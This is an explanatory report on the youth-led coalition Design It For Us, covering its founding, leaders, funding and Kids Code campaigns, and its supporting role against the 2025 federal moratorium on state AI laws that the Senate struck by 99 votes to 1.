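# Design It For Us and the campaign against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

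## What is Design It For Us, and who runs and funds it?

Design It For Us is a youth-led American coalition that campaigns for laws to protect children and teenagers online. It grew out of a 2022 campaign for a California law, took its present form in March 2023, and has since lobbied Congress and several state legislatures, mostly about social media. In 2025 it joined the campaign against a proposed federal moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate struck the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

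That fight was about preemption, meaning a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. Under the US Constitution, federal law wins where the two conflict, and Congress decides how much room to leave the states. It can set minimum standards that states may exceed, set maximum standards that they may not exceed, or forbid them to act. The coalition had a stake in preemption before it had much to do with AI, because the laws it has helped to pass are state laws, and a broad enough federal statute could override them all at once.

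### From a California bill to a national coalition

The coalition formed around the idea behind the UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a set of rules for online services that children use. The code took effect in 2021, and that December American child-safety and privacy organisations began campaigning for similar rules, according to Fairplay's *Leading Advocates Launch Push For Design Code To Protect Kids Online* (2021). One of them was Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigned against the largest technology companies.

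California's legislature took up a design code the next year and passed it unanimously. Accountable Tech teamed up with groups run by Emma Lembke, a university student and its former intern. Lembke had founded the Log Off Movement, which encourages young people to rethink their relationship with social media. According to Accountable Tech's *Youth Activist Emma Lembke to Testify on Online Harms Before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), the partners helped to pass the bill and launched "Design It For Us", then a multimedia project in which young people explained what they wanted from online spaces.

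Design It For Us was formed after the California campaign. It gives March 2023 as its founding date and credits "just a handful of young people". Some accounts, such as Saltonstall (2024), in *How A Young and Celebrated Advocate Took Inspiration From the UWS*, put the founding in 2022 because they date it from that campaign.

Who founded the coalition is less clear. InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopaedia of advocacy groups run by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls Lembke the founder and traces the coalition to two groups she started or helped to start, Log Off and Tech(nically) Politics. A speaker biography, EPIC's *Zamaan Qureshi*, calls Qureshi a co-founder. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Lembke and Qureshi were both running the coalition within months of its launch. But both understate the role of Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that was publicly claiming in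 February 2023, a month before the coalition existed, to have helped launch the campaign.

### Who has led it

Lembke and Qureshi were the first co-chairs. Both were 21 when The Up and Up, a newsletter on young voters, profiled them in *'This is an attempt to protect the next generation'*. Lembke had testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that February. Qureshi, a student at American University, also worked for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of outside critics of Meta. He told the newsletter he got involved because lawmakers weren't hearing from young people after the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal research.

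Arielle Geismar, a former gun-control organiser, was co-chair by December 2024, when Saltonstall profiled her at 23. Lembke had still appeared for the coalition at the South by Southwest festival that March, in SXSW's *Beyond Big Tech*, so Geismar probably took over as the second co-chair between those dates. She had left the post by the time Hopelab, which funds work on young people's mental health, announced in 2025 that she was joining its board and described co-chair as her most recent role.

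Qureshi signed an email as co-chair endorsing two bills to reduce Apple's and Google's control over app stores, and the EPIC biography lists his job as director of campaigns and policy. He was still speaking for the coalition in 2026, in Hopelab's *Young Leaders on their Hopes for Responsible Technology*. It is unclear who has been the other co-chair since Geismar left. The coalition describes its leadership as two co-chairs and a team of organising directors, all aged 18 to 26.

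### How a design code works

An age-appropriate design code, or Kids Code, requires online services to build in safety and privacy from the start if minors are likely to use them. In April 2023, while a similar bill was moving through Maryland's legislature, Accountable Tech's *protect children online* (2023) summarized California's version for supporters as requiring platforms to put children's wellbeing first and give them more privacy by default.

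Before a company offers a new feature that under-18s are likely to use, the California act requires it to write an assessment of how the feature could harm them and a timed plan to reduce the risk. The company must then estimate which users are children or, failing that, give every user a child's level of protection. Privacy settings must start at their strictest. The company may not use a child's data in ways it knows are materially harmful, or use manipulative design to get a child to share more data. The state attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

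NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop the law on First Amendment grounds. It argues that a company cannot assess whether a feature will harm children without judging whether the posts and videos the feature delivers are harmful. The state would then be pressing companies to suppress lawful speech that it could not ban itself. Age estimation also burdens adults, who may have to give up some privacy to read lawful material. InfluenceWatch more bluntly accuses the coalition of wanting to curtail speech "under the pretext" of safety.

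The courts have mostly sided with NetChoice. A federal judge blocked the California law in September 2023, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the harm assessments, because they made companies give opinions on content, but sent most of the rest back for closer study. The judge blocked the law again in March 2025, and Accountable Tech (2025) issued a statement the same day. This ruling went further than the first because it addressed the threshold that defines a design code. The judge reasoned that a law's coverage depends on content if it applies to services "likely to be accessed by children". Maryland's code has a very similar threshold, and NetChoice sued over that law in early 2025.

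Supporters answer that the codes regulate products, because they govern how a company uses data and sets its defaults, regardless of what anyone posts. The coalition's 2023 policy platform compares social media to cars, which everyone expects to have seatbelts. This argument seems right for rules that switch off location tracking or make a teenager's profile private, since no one has to look at content to follow them. It is much weaker for the assessments, and the appeals court made roughly the same distinction.

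### What it has won, and what it claims

Design It For Us claims on its website to have "led the successful passage" of design codes in Maryland and Vermont. Maryland's law dates from 2024, and Vermont's legislature passed its code in May 2025, about ten days after supporters turned out to press for it. But *Youth digital privacy battles spark in states* (2023), a news report that Accountable Tech reposted, lists 5Rights, Accountable Tech, ParentsTogether and Design It For Us as the organisations behind the state bills. Design It For Us was a visible partner in a joint campaign, and its particular contribution was organising young people in those states.

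Design It For Us has put most of its effort in Congress into two bills, which Qureshi described to Accountable Tech's youth campaign manager in *Tech accountability victories through kids safety* (Rice, 2023). The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would make platforms responsible for reducing certain harms to minors, including cyberbullying and recommendations that promote suicide, and would let users turn off feeds tuned for engagement. COPPA 2.0 would update the 1998 children's privacy law by extending protection through age 16, banning targeted advertising to minors, and making it harder for companies to claim they did not know a user was a child.

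In July 2023 six of the coalition's core members went to Washington, met almost a dozen elected officials, and planted more than 100 lawn signs in front of the Capitol with young people's stories from over 25 states. A week later the Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills unanimously. Qureshi told Rice he felt the coalition had "played a role". It may have, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. KOSA already had 44 cosponsors, split evenly between the parties, and the five legislators Rice names from the week's meetings were all Democrats.

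The full Senate passed the two bills as a package in July 2024, by 91 votes to 3. The coalition presents that vote as one of its achievements, but the bills are not law. The House never voted on the package, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Both chambers of Congress took up kids' online safety again in 2026 and produced different bills. The House passed its package in June by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care, a general legal obligation to avoid causing harm, which senators regard as essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*). Roll Call had already identified this disagreement over the duty of care as the main obstacle to a deal (2026, *Kids online safety push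 clouded by House-Senate divide*).

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and sent it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day. The bills dealt with addictive design and AI chatbots, and several senators had by then dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Three years after the coalition's week in Washington, KOSA had cleared the same committee again but still had to pass the House.

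### Testing Instagram, and a first step into AI

In May 2025 the coalition helped Accountable Tech test Instagram Teen Accounts. Meta had begun placing teenagers in these accounts automatically, with content limits and privacy settings already switched on. Accountable Tech asked five of the coalition's members to use Teen Accounts and record what Instagram showed them. The two groups reported that Instagram had recommended sexual, hateful and body-shaming posts to the testers. Accountable Tech concluded that the accounts "don't always live up to Meta's promises".

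Meta called the report flawed and replied that the posts in question came to a fraction of one per cent of what the testers would have seen. The two sides can both be right. Five accounts are enough to show that a filter lets some posts through, but far too few to show how often this happens for tens of millions of teenagers. The testers also belonged to a group that campaigns for regulating the company. But Meta's percentage is a poor measure of harm, since even a few such posts could harm a teenager with an eating disorder.

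The coalition was starting to work on AI at about the same time. In late 2024 Geismar was leading its support for a bill against fake depictions of people online, which AI had made much easier to produce. The coalition also supported a brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit brought by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. The company made a new version of the First Amendment argument, claiming that the Constitution protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that claim at that early stage of the case.

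### The money and the legal home

The coalition's best-documented income comes from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from foundations and a few other donors. The fund has chosen Design It For Us in all three of its grant rounds. It announced the first selection in *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023), the second in *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025), and the third in April 2026 (Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, 2026).

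| Round | Total announced | Groups | Range for a single grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2 million | 26 | none announced |
| 2025 | $2.4 million | 18 | $50,000 to $125,000 |
| 2026 | $1.9 million | 24 | $50,000 to $100,000 |

The fund does not announce what each group receives, but its grant ranges put the coalition's 2025 and 2026 grants together at between $100,000 and $225,000. If the 2023 grant also fell within the fund's usual range of $50,000 to $125,000, the three would total between $150,000 and $350,000, enough to pay for a very small staff. The ranges are a better guide than an average, because dividing the 2025 total by the number of groups gives about $133,000 each. That is more than the fund's maximum grant, so some of the money must have gone elsewhere.

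The fund's donors include the Omidyar Network, Hopelab, Pivotal (Melinda French Gates's organisation) and the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Pinterest, a social media company of the kind that design codes regulate, has also been a donor since 2025, so it helps pay for a coalition whose slogan is about taking on Big Tech. That is relevant to judging the coalition's independence, but it is weak evidence of any influence because the money is pooled and a steering committee picks the grantees.

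Small donors also contribute. Design It For Us says on its donation form that gifts made through its website go to ActBlue Civics, a payment processor that passes them on to the recipient. The form does not include the name of the legal entity that ultimately receives the money.

Citing a company register it consulted in September 2023, InfluenceWatch reports that "Design It For Us" is a registered trade name of the North Fund, a Washington nonprofit that the consultancy Arabella Advisors then administered. The North Fund is a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that legally houses projects and receives money for them. Its *How We Work* describes taking applications from the leaders of campaigns and educational initiatives. InfluenceWatch is the only source for the link, but the donation form is consistent with it, because the form uses ActBlue Civics, which handles gifts to social-welfare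 organisations such as the North Fund. These organisations may lobby freely, and their donors get no tax deduction.

The Youth Power Fund's grants are harder to explain, because that fund supports groups eligible for charitable status, which is a different tax category. The coalition may have had a second sponsor that was a charity, but this is a guess. Accountable Tech had such an arrangement for its education arm, which the Ford Foundation gave $200,000 in October 2023 through a charity called the New Venture Fund. The coalition's total budget is hard to establish because a sponsored project's income and spending are merged into its sponsor's accounts, so it files no tax return of its own.

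Accountable Tech also gave the coalition staff time, which would not show up as a grant. Rice wrote in 2023 that she spent most of her working time at Accountable Tech with youth leaders, including Qureshi. He later joined its payroll. Children and Screens' *Zamaan Qureshi* lists him as both the coalition's co-chair and a senior campaigns associate at Accountable Tech. That support ended in August 2025, when Accountable Tech announced that it was closing after five years. Its last posts directed its followers to Design It For Us, which has since called itself independent.

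### Is it grassroots?

InfluenceWatch argues that the coalition only "presents itself as" a grassroots group, but it bases this mainly on the North Fund registration, which is poor evidence. Fiscal sponsorship is an ordinary way for a small group to accept grants without setting up its own nonprofit. The sponsor keeps the group's books but doesn't necessarily choose its campaigns. The profile is also careless in places. It describes the Youth Power Fund as Archewell's, when Archewell was one of fourteen donors in 2023. It also treats the North Fund link as if it undercut the coalition's claim to have leaders aged 18 to 26, though the ages of all three known co-chairs support that claim.

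The coalition counts 330 members in 37 states, 18 member organisations and a wider "youth network" of more than 12,000. The network is presumably something like a mailing list, so 330 is the better measure of membership. Members seem to have a real say. Qureshi told Rice that they had endorsed three bills "democratically" in 2023, and the coalition says it mobilises for a bill when a supermajority supports it. According to Children and Screens, it also based its Declaration of Digital Rights, a statement of what young people want from technology, on polling of students. All of this is the coalition's own account, and it has not said how large the supermajority must be or whether individuals and organisations vote on the same terms.

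Calling the coalition "grassroots" is an overstatement if the word means a movement that started itself and lives on its members' contributions. There is a stronger case for this than the one InfluenceWatch makes. An established advocacy group helped launch the campaign, assigned staff to it and later employed one of its co-chairs. Foundations supply the only sizeable income anyone can trace. They also fund the coalition's allies, and six of the eight youth groups that InfluenceWatch lists as its supporters received money from the same Youth Power Fund in 2023. "Youth-led" does look accurate, and the members are real people with some control over what the coalition endorses.

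## What would the moratorium have done, and why did the Senate strike it?

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws. Stanford researchers counted 131 such laws enacted by 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup, a technology news site. California had 20 laws at stake and 30 bills before its legislature. The ban was a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The ban's sponsors rewrote it several times between May and the end of June 2025, and the Senate removed it hours after a deal between two Republicans fell through.

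### The House version

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). The ban was in section 43201(c), which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints in full. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States would not have had to repeal their laws, and no grant depended on their compliance.

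Much of the section's reach came from its definition of an automated decision system. The definition covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Software that screens tenants or job applicants clearly fits. The recommendation feeds that Kids Codes regulate arguably fit too, so the ban could have applied to laws that Design It For Us had helped to pass.

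The exemptions were narrow. A state could have kept enforcing a law whose main purpose and effect was to clear obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption, provided the law put no special requirements on AI. Because these conditions were joined with "and", an ordinary consumer-protection law was not exempt if the text was read literally, although a court might have found that such a law did not regulate AI in the first place. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a late change also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone over an election deepfake, but could not have enforced a civil fine for the same video.

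### The Senate version and the broadband money

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. The presiding officer rules with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws neither raises nor spends money, so it probably would not have survived an objection.

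Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, dealt with this in his 5 June text by tying the ban to BEAD, a $42 billion grant programme that PolitiFact describes as the largest federal broadband investment to date. After a revision on 25 June, the committee called the ban a "temporary pause". It still lasted ten years and covered the same kinds of law, but a state could now keep enforcing its AI laws by giving up federal money.

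The main dispute was over how much money the pause put at risk. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and applied only to states that sought part of a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Her argument, set out in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, depends on the two steps by which the money is committed. The Commerce Department had already obligated it to the states, meaning it had made a legal commitment to pay, but the states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. The new text blocked that second step for any state that didn't comply with the pause, and it applied to money under "this section", which was the statute for the entire programme.

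Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had been promised $317 million and had a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with AI. Utah could have turned down money from the new fund and still been unable to spend the $317 million. The Commerce Department could then have cancelled that allocation and offered it back on the condition that Utah accept the pause.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, read the text the same way in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). It also pointed to a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", a result that a truly voluntary scheme could not have guaranteed.

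The opponents had the better argument about the 25 June wording. The parliamentarian had approved that text but then reportedly advised Cruz to rewrite it. Cruz did so on 27 June, and the Center for American Progress acknowledged that the new version fixed nearly every problem it had raised about the older funding. Cantwell still argued that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new fund. She was predicting how an official would use his discretion, which is much harder to prove from the text.

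### The case for a moratorium, and the states' reply

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it. Supporters mostly argued that conflicting rules would be costly to comply with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with 50 sets of regulation. Smaller firms have fewer lawyers to handle compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes a statement from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which warned that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups".

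Supporters also worried about China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that American companies were competing with countries that had coordinated national strategies. Others wanted to give Congress time to write a national law. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was one of them, even though he had signed his state's AI Act the year before.

Two months after the vote, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued to a House subcommittee that one state's AI rules could affect people who have no vote there (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He argued that a developer cannot afford to train a separate version of its most advanced model for each state, because a single training run can take months and vast computing power. If California regulates how companies train these models, people in every other state get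 the model that California's rules produce. Frazier contrasted this with California's restrictions on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023 and which did not force producers elsewhere to change their whole operation.

This is a good argument for national rules on training but a poor one for the moratorium, which also covered how people use AI. Frazier himself would let states police deceptive practices and require disclosures in particular settings, and many of the laws at risk were of this sort. North Dakota, for example, bans the use of AI to deny health care unless a licensed physician steps in, and no developer has to retrain a model to comply.

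The federalism argument against the moratorium starts from the same state laws. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that states were testing responses to harms their residents had already reported, and that the ban would have ended those experiments whether or not they conflicted with federal policy. Hung also doubts that the House version respected the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The practical objection seems stronger. Preemption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, and here there was no federal rule. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, told his followers that Congress was "quite capable of failing to act while also banning states from acting", as Fortune (2025) reported. A ten-year ban might also have made a federal law less likely, since companies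 already free of state rules would have had little reason to ask for one.

State officials of both parties made similar objections. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and hundreds of Republican and Democratic legislators from all 50 states followed in early June. The most awkward letter for Cruz came from 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. They objected to a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", words that Venzke (2025) quoted to senators on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union. Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represent those governors' states, including the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. By 27 June a "rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans was forming against the ban, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

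### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the Republican Cruz most needed to win over. She was a lead sponsor of KOSA, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On Sunday 29 June she announced a compromise with Cruz, described in The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. It cut the pause to five years, kept the link to the $500 million fund, and exempted some kinds of state law, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

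But the exemption covered a listed law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models or systems. That evening, legal analysts Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition would probably defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to block it, which would have left judges to decide for each law how much burden was too much.

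Supporters read the new text more generously. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* maintains that generally applicable laws were already exempt and that the deal simply named some of them. This is plausible for a fraud statute that happens to cover a chatbot company, but less so for a child-safety law aimed at recommendation algorithms, because such a law is meant to burden those algorithms. Cantwell and several advocacy groups went further and said that states would have to prove their laws imposed no undue burden. The clause did not assign the burden of proof, though the uncertainty alone could have deterred a state from enforcing its laws.

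The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday, as the Senate worked through amendments to the budget bill, opponents focused on the burden test, and that night Blackburn withdrew. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law, so she did not oppose preemption in principle.

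Democrats already had an amendment to strike the moratorium, from Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts. Blackburn joined Cantwell in offering another, which gave Republicans a version with a Republican as lead sponsor. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012." Whitford (2025) reports in *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws* that Cruz conceded on the floor that his compromise had collapsed, and that Blackburn then introduced the amendment. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July.

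Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against striking the moratorium. He opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election. News reports did not give the reason for his vote, so he may not have supported the moratorium.

### Why its supporters voted to remove it

Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Before the vote he had warned that any Republican who did so would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. On the floor he still defended the deal, said Trump had called it "terrific", and blamed "outside interests" for its failure.

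The vote count had changed. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and four Republicans, including Blackburn, had opposed the provision from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. That made 51 votes, exactly the majority needed to strike it. Cruz said afterwards that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. These numbers suggest a much closer vote, but they support his view that her decision mattered a great deal.

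Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Their votes would not have saved it, and many of them would have been opposing their own governor and siding with technology companies that many conservative voters distrusted. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

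The moratorium also put the larger bill at risk. The Senate passed that bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could not lose any votes over AI. The House had passed its version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, refused to support the final bill if the moratorium stayed in.

The vote shows that a majority opposed the moratorium and that almost no other senators thought it worth defending once it was lost, but not how many would have accepted a narrower version. Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without it. Brett Guthrie, who chairs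 the House committee where the moratorium began, had already promised to keep trying, saying "We're still gonna work it," according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

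## What did Design It For Us do against the moratorium, and how much did it matter?

Design It For Us had a supporting role in the campaign. In the two weeks before the vote, it backed a petition and signed two joint letters to Congress, all led by other organisations, and put out a short statement on the Cruz–Blackburn deal. The coalition does not seem to have written to Congress in its own name or met senators about the moratorium, though it had publicised its meetings about KOSA two years earlier.

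### What it signed and what it didn't

Advocacy groups began writing to Congress within a week of the House committee's 14 May vote for the ban. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, sent House members *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) on 19 May with more than 100 co-signers. It sent senators a second letter with the same title on 25 June. Design It For Us signed neither letter.

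On 21 May a different alliance, concerned mainly with children, wrote to congressional leaders. Its leaders were Common Sense Media, Fairplay and two youth-led groups: Encode, which works on AI policy, and the Young People's Alliance. Common Sense Media (2025) said 77 organisations backed the letter but named only the four leaders in its announcement, so it is unclear whether Design It For Us signed.

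Design It For Us's first documented action against the moratorium came on 17 June. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists the coalition as one of ten supporters of a petition to remove the moratorium. The petition's coordinators included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit. Accountable Tech was still working closely with Design It For Us, which may explain how the coalition came to join. The petition already had 25,000 signatures by 4 June, according to Axios.

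Design It For Us then signed the children's alliance's letter of 27 June, and another on 30 June that attacked the Cruz–Blackburn text. The other two youth-led groups did much more.

| Date (2025) | Action | Design It For Us | Encode | Young People's Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May | Demand Progress letter to the House | did not sign | signed | signed |
| 21 May | Children's alliance letter, 77 groups | unclear | co-led | co-led |
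| 17 June | Petition, over 60,000 names | supported | supported | supported |
| 25 June | Demand Progress letter to the Senate | did not sign | signed | signed |
| 27 June | Children's alliance letter, over 140 groups | signed | co-led | co-led |
| 30 June | Letter on the Cruz–Blackburn text, over 130 groups | signed | co-led | co-led |

Only two sentences about the moratorium, both from 30 June, are clearly the coalition's own. "Young people shouldn't be collateral damage in Big Tech's AI rush," it said, adding that the deal left loopholes that could weaken laws protecting young people and "block justice for those already harmed". Cantwell's staff published the statement with those of 11 other groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Their earlier round-up for the committee, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons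 to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quoted Encode but not Design It For Us.

### The argument about children

The 27 June letter was mostly about harm to children. It cited a survey in which 15% of high school students knew a classmate who had been targeted with AI-generated sexual images. It also warned about chatbots that encourage self-harm and feeds that show teenagers videos about eating disorders. The signatories argued that lawmakers had waited too long to act on social media and were about to repeat the mistake with AI.

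In places they overstated what the ban would do. They wrote that it would stop states from enacting AI protections, but it would have stopped only enforcement, and by then only in states that took money from the new $500 million fund. Their claims about the exemptions were better supported, since the 27 June text had none that fitted a rule written specifically for AI companions.

The Cruz–Blackburn deal addressed that objection by naming child safety, so the 30 June letter focused on the deal's burden test. The letter's signatories argued that states had recently passed many of the listed laws to deal with problems created by algorithms and AI, and that such laws "burden AI systems by design".

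### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act was the most important test case because Blackburn had cited it as a reason for opposing the moratorium. The 2024 act extended an older law on names and likenesses to cover voices. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who supplies software whose main purpose is to imitate people without their permission.

The act was on the deal's list of exemptions but still had to pass the burden test. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) notes that the law also had to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" behind it. The signatories of the 30 June letter called the act "certain to have a disproportionate impact on AI" and concluded that it would probably fail the burden test.

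Whether the act would have survived depends on what the burden must be disproportionate to. If judges compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies, the software provision would probably have failed, because it affects hardly anyone outside AI. If they compared the burden with the harm the law prevents, the act could well have survived, because a ban on tools built for impersonating singers barely burdens other developers. Judges also try not to read a statute in a way that leaves one of its exemptions with nothing to exempt, which favours the comparison with harm. The rule on voices was more likely to survive than the software provision, because a human impressionist can break it too.

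Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed a moratorium in 2024, argued that states would remain free to pass technology-neutral rules (Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*). Tennessee could have kept a rule against voice imitation by any method. But it might have lost its provision on software, which lets a singer sue the company behind a cloning tool as well as the person who used it.

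So the letter was too confident about the outcome, but right that there was a serious risk. Blackburn had negotiated an exemption to protect this Tennessee law, but a court would have had to decide whether the exemption applied. The Kids Codes that Design It For Us had campaigned for faced the same uncertainty. The burden test could have given NetChoice a second argument in its lawsuit over Maryland's code.

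### Would the deal have blocked lawsuits?

The coalition's phrase about blocking justice presumably refers to lawsuits against technology companies. In announcing their amendment, Cantwell and Markey similarly warned that the deal would affect "thousands of pending lawsuits" over social media algorithms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

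A ban on states enforcing their AI laws might not stop a family from suing. On 28 June, Encode AI (2025) warned that the ban would push states to write AI laws that private citizens enforce in court, so Encode seems to have assumed that private suits could continue.

The new text made this less clear by mentioning common law, the judge-made rules on negligence and similar wrongs that many of the families rely on. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, read the text as barring anyone from enforcing common law against AI if doing so placed an undue burden on companies. The Institute for Law and AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, also thought the burden test covered everything on the list, partly because of where a comma fell. But it thought common law would probably pass the test because it is so general.

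The institute's view is more convincing. Negligence law requires social media companies to take reasonable care, just as it requires carmakers to. The deal posed more risk to lawsuits by state attorneys general, because in those cases the state itself is enforcing its law, although many of these lawsuits rely on consumer-protection statutes of the kind the deal listed. Companies could have used the clause to delay cases in states that took the new money. The coalition had good reason to worry about delay, but much less reason to suggest that the deal would block families from suing.

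### Two more objections to the deal

The signatories also pointed out that $500 million is not much to divide among the states, averaging about $10 million each. They expected rich states with AI laws to turn the money down, which would leave the patchwork of state rules intact. This was a good reply to the industry's main argument, but it undercut their own warning about safeguards "in all fifty states", because a state that refused the money could have kept enforcing its laws.

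Conservatives made a version of this argument better suited to Republican senators. In the magazine Compact, Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, cited Heritage Foundation scholars who expected the scheme to do the most harm to poorer Republican states that depend on federal broadband money, while New York and California could afford to keep regulating.

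The letter also objected to the shorter, five-year term, arguing that temporary federal moratoria easily become permanent. It gave no example, but a close one is the ban on state taxes on internet access, which Congress passed for three years in 1998, kept renewing, and made permanent in 2016.

### Who was in the alliance

The two June letters brought together organisations that rarely work on the same side. The NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers signed both, as did anti-trafficking groups such as Shared Hope International and religious conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy. Unions, civil rights groups and progressive campaigners signed Demand Progress's letters, but no obviously conservative organisation did. Cruz said on the Senate floor that the moratorium's defeat would please "radical left-wing groups", but that phrase poorly describes the June letters'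 signatories.

Some signatories had a professional interest. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families suing technology companies, signed both letters, and the trial lawyers' association signed the first. This helps explain why pending lawsuits featured in the 30 June letter, though it doesn't make the signatories' reading of the text wrong.

The alliance held together because its members had to agree only on removing one provision. Cantwell's staff printed the coalition's statement directly above one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has campaigned against KOSA.

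Encode did the most of the three youth-led groups. It co-led the letters and launched a campaign with Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project to track senators' votes and mobilise their constituents. The Young People's Alliance also co-led the letters, and its director, Sam Hiner, argued that a ban would give technology companies the leverage to stop federal legislation too. Design It For Us contributed its name and an explicitly young perspective.

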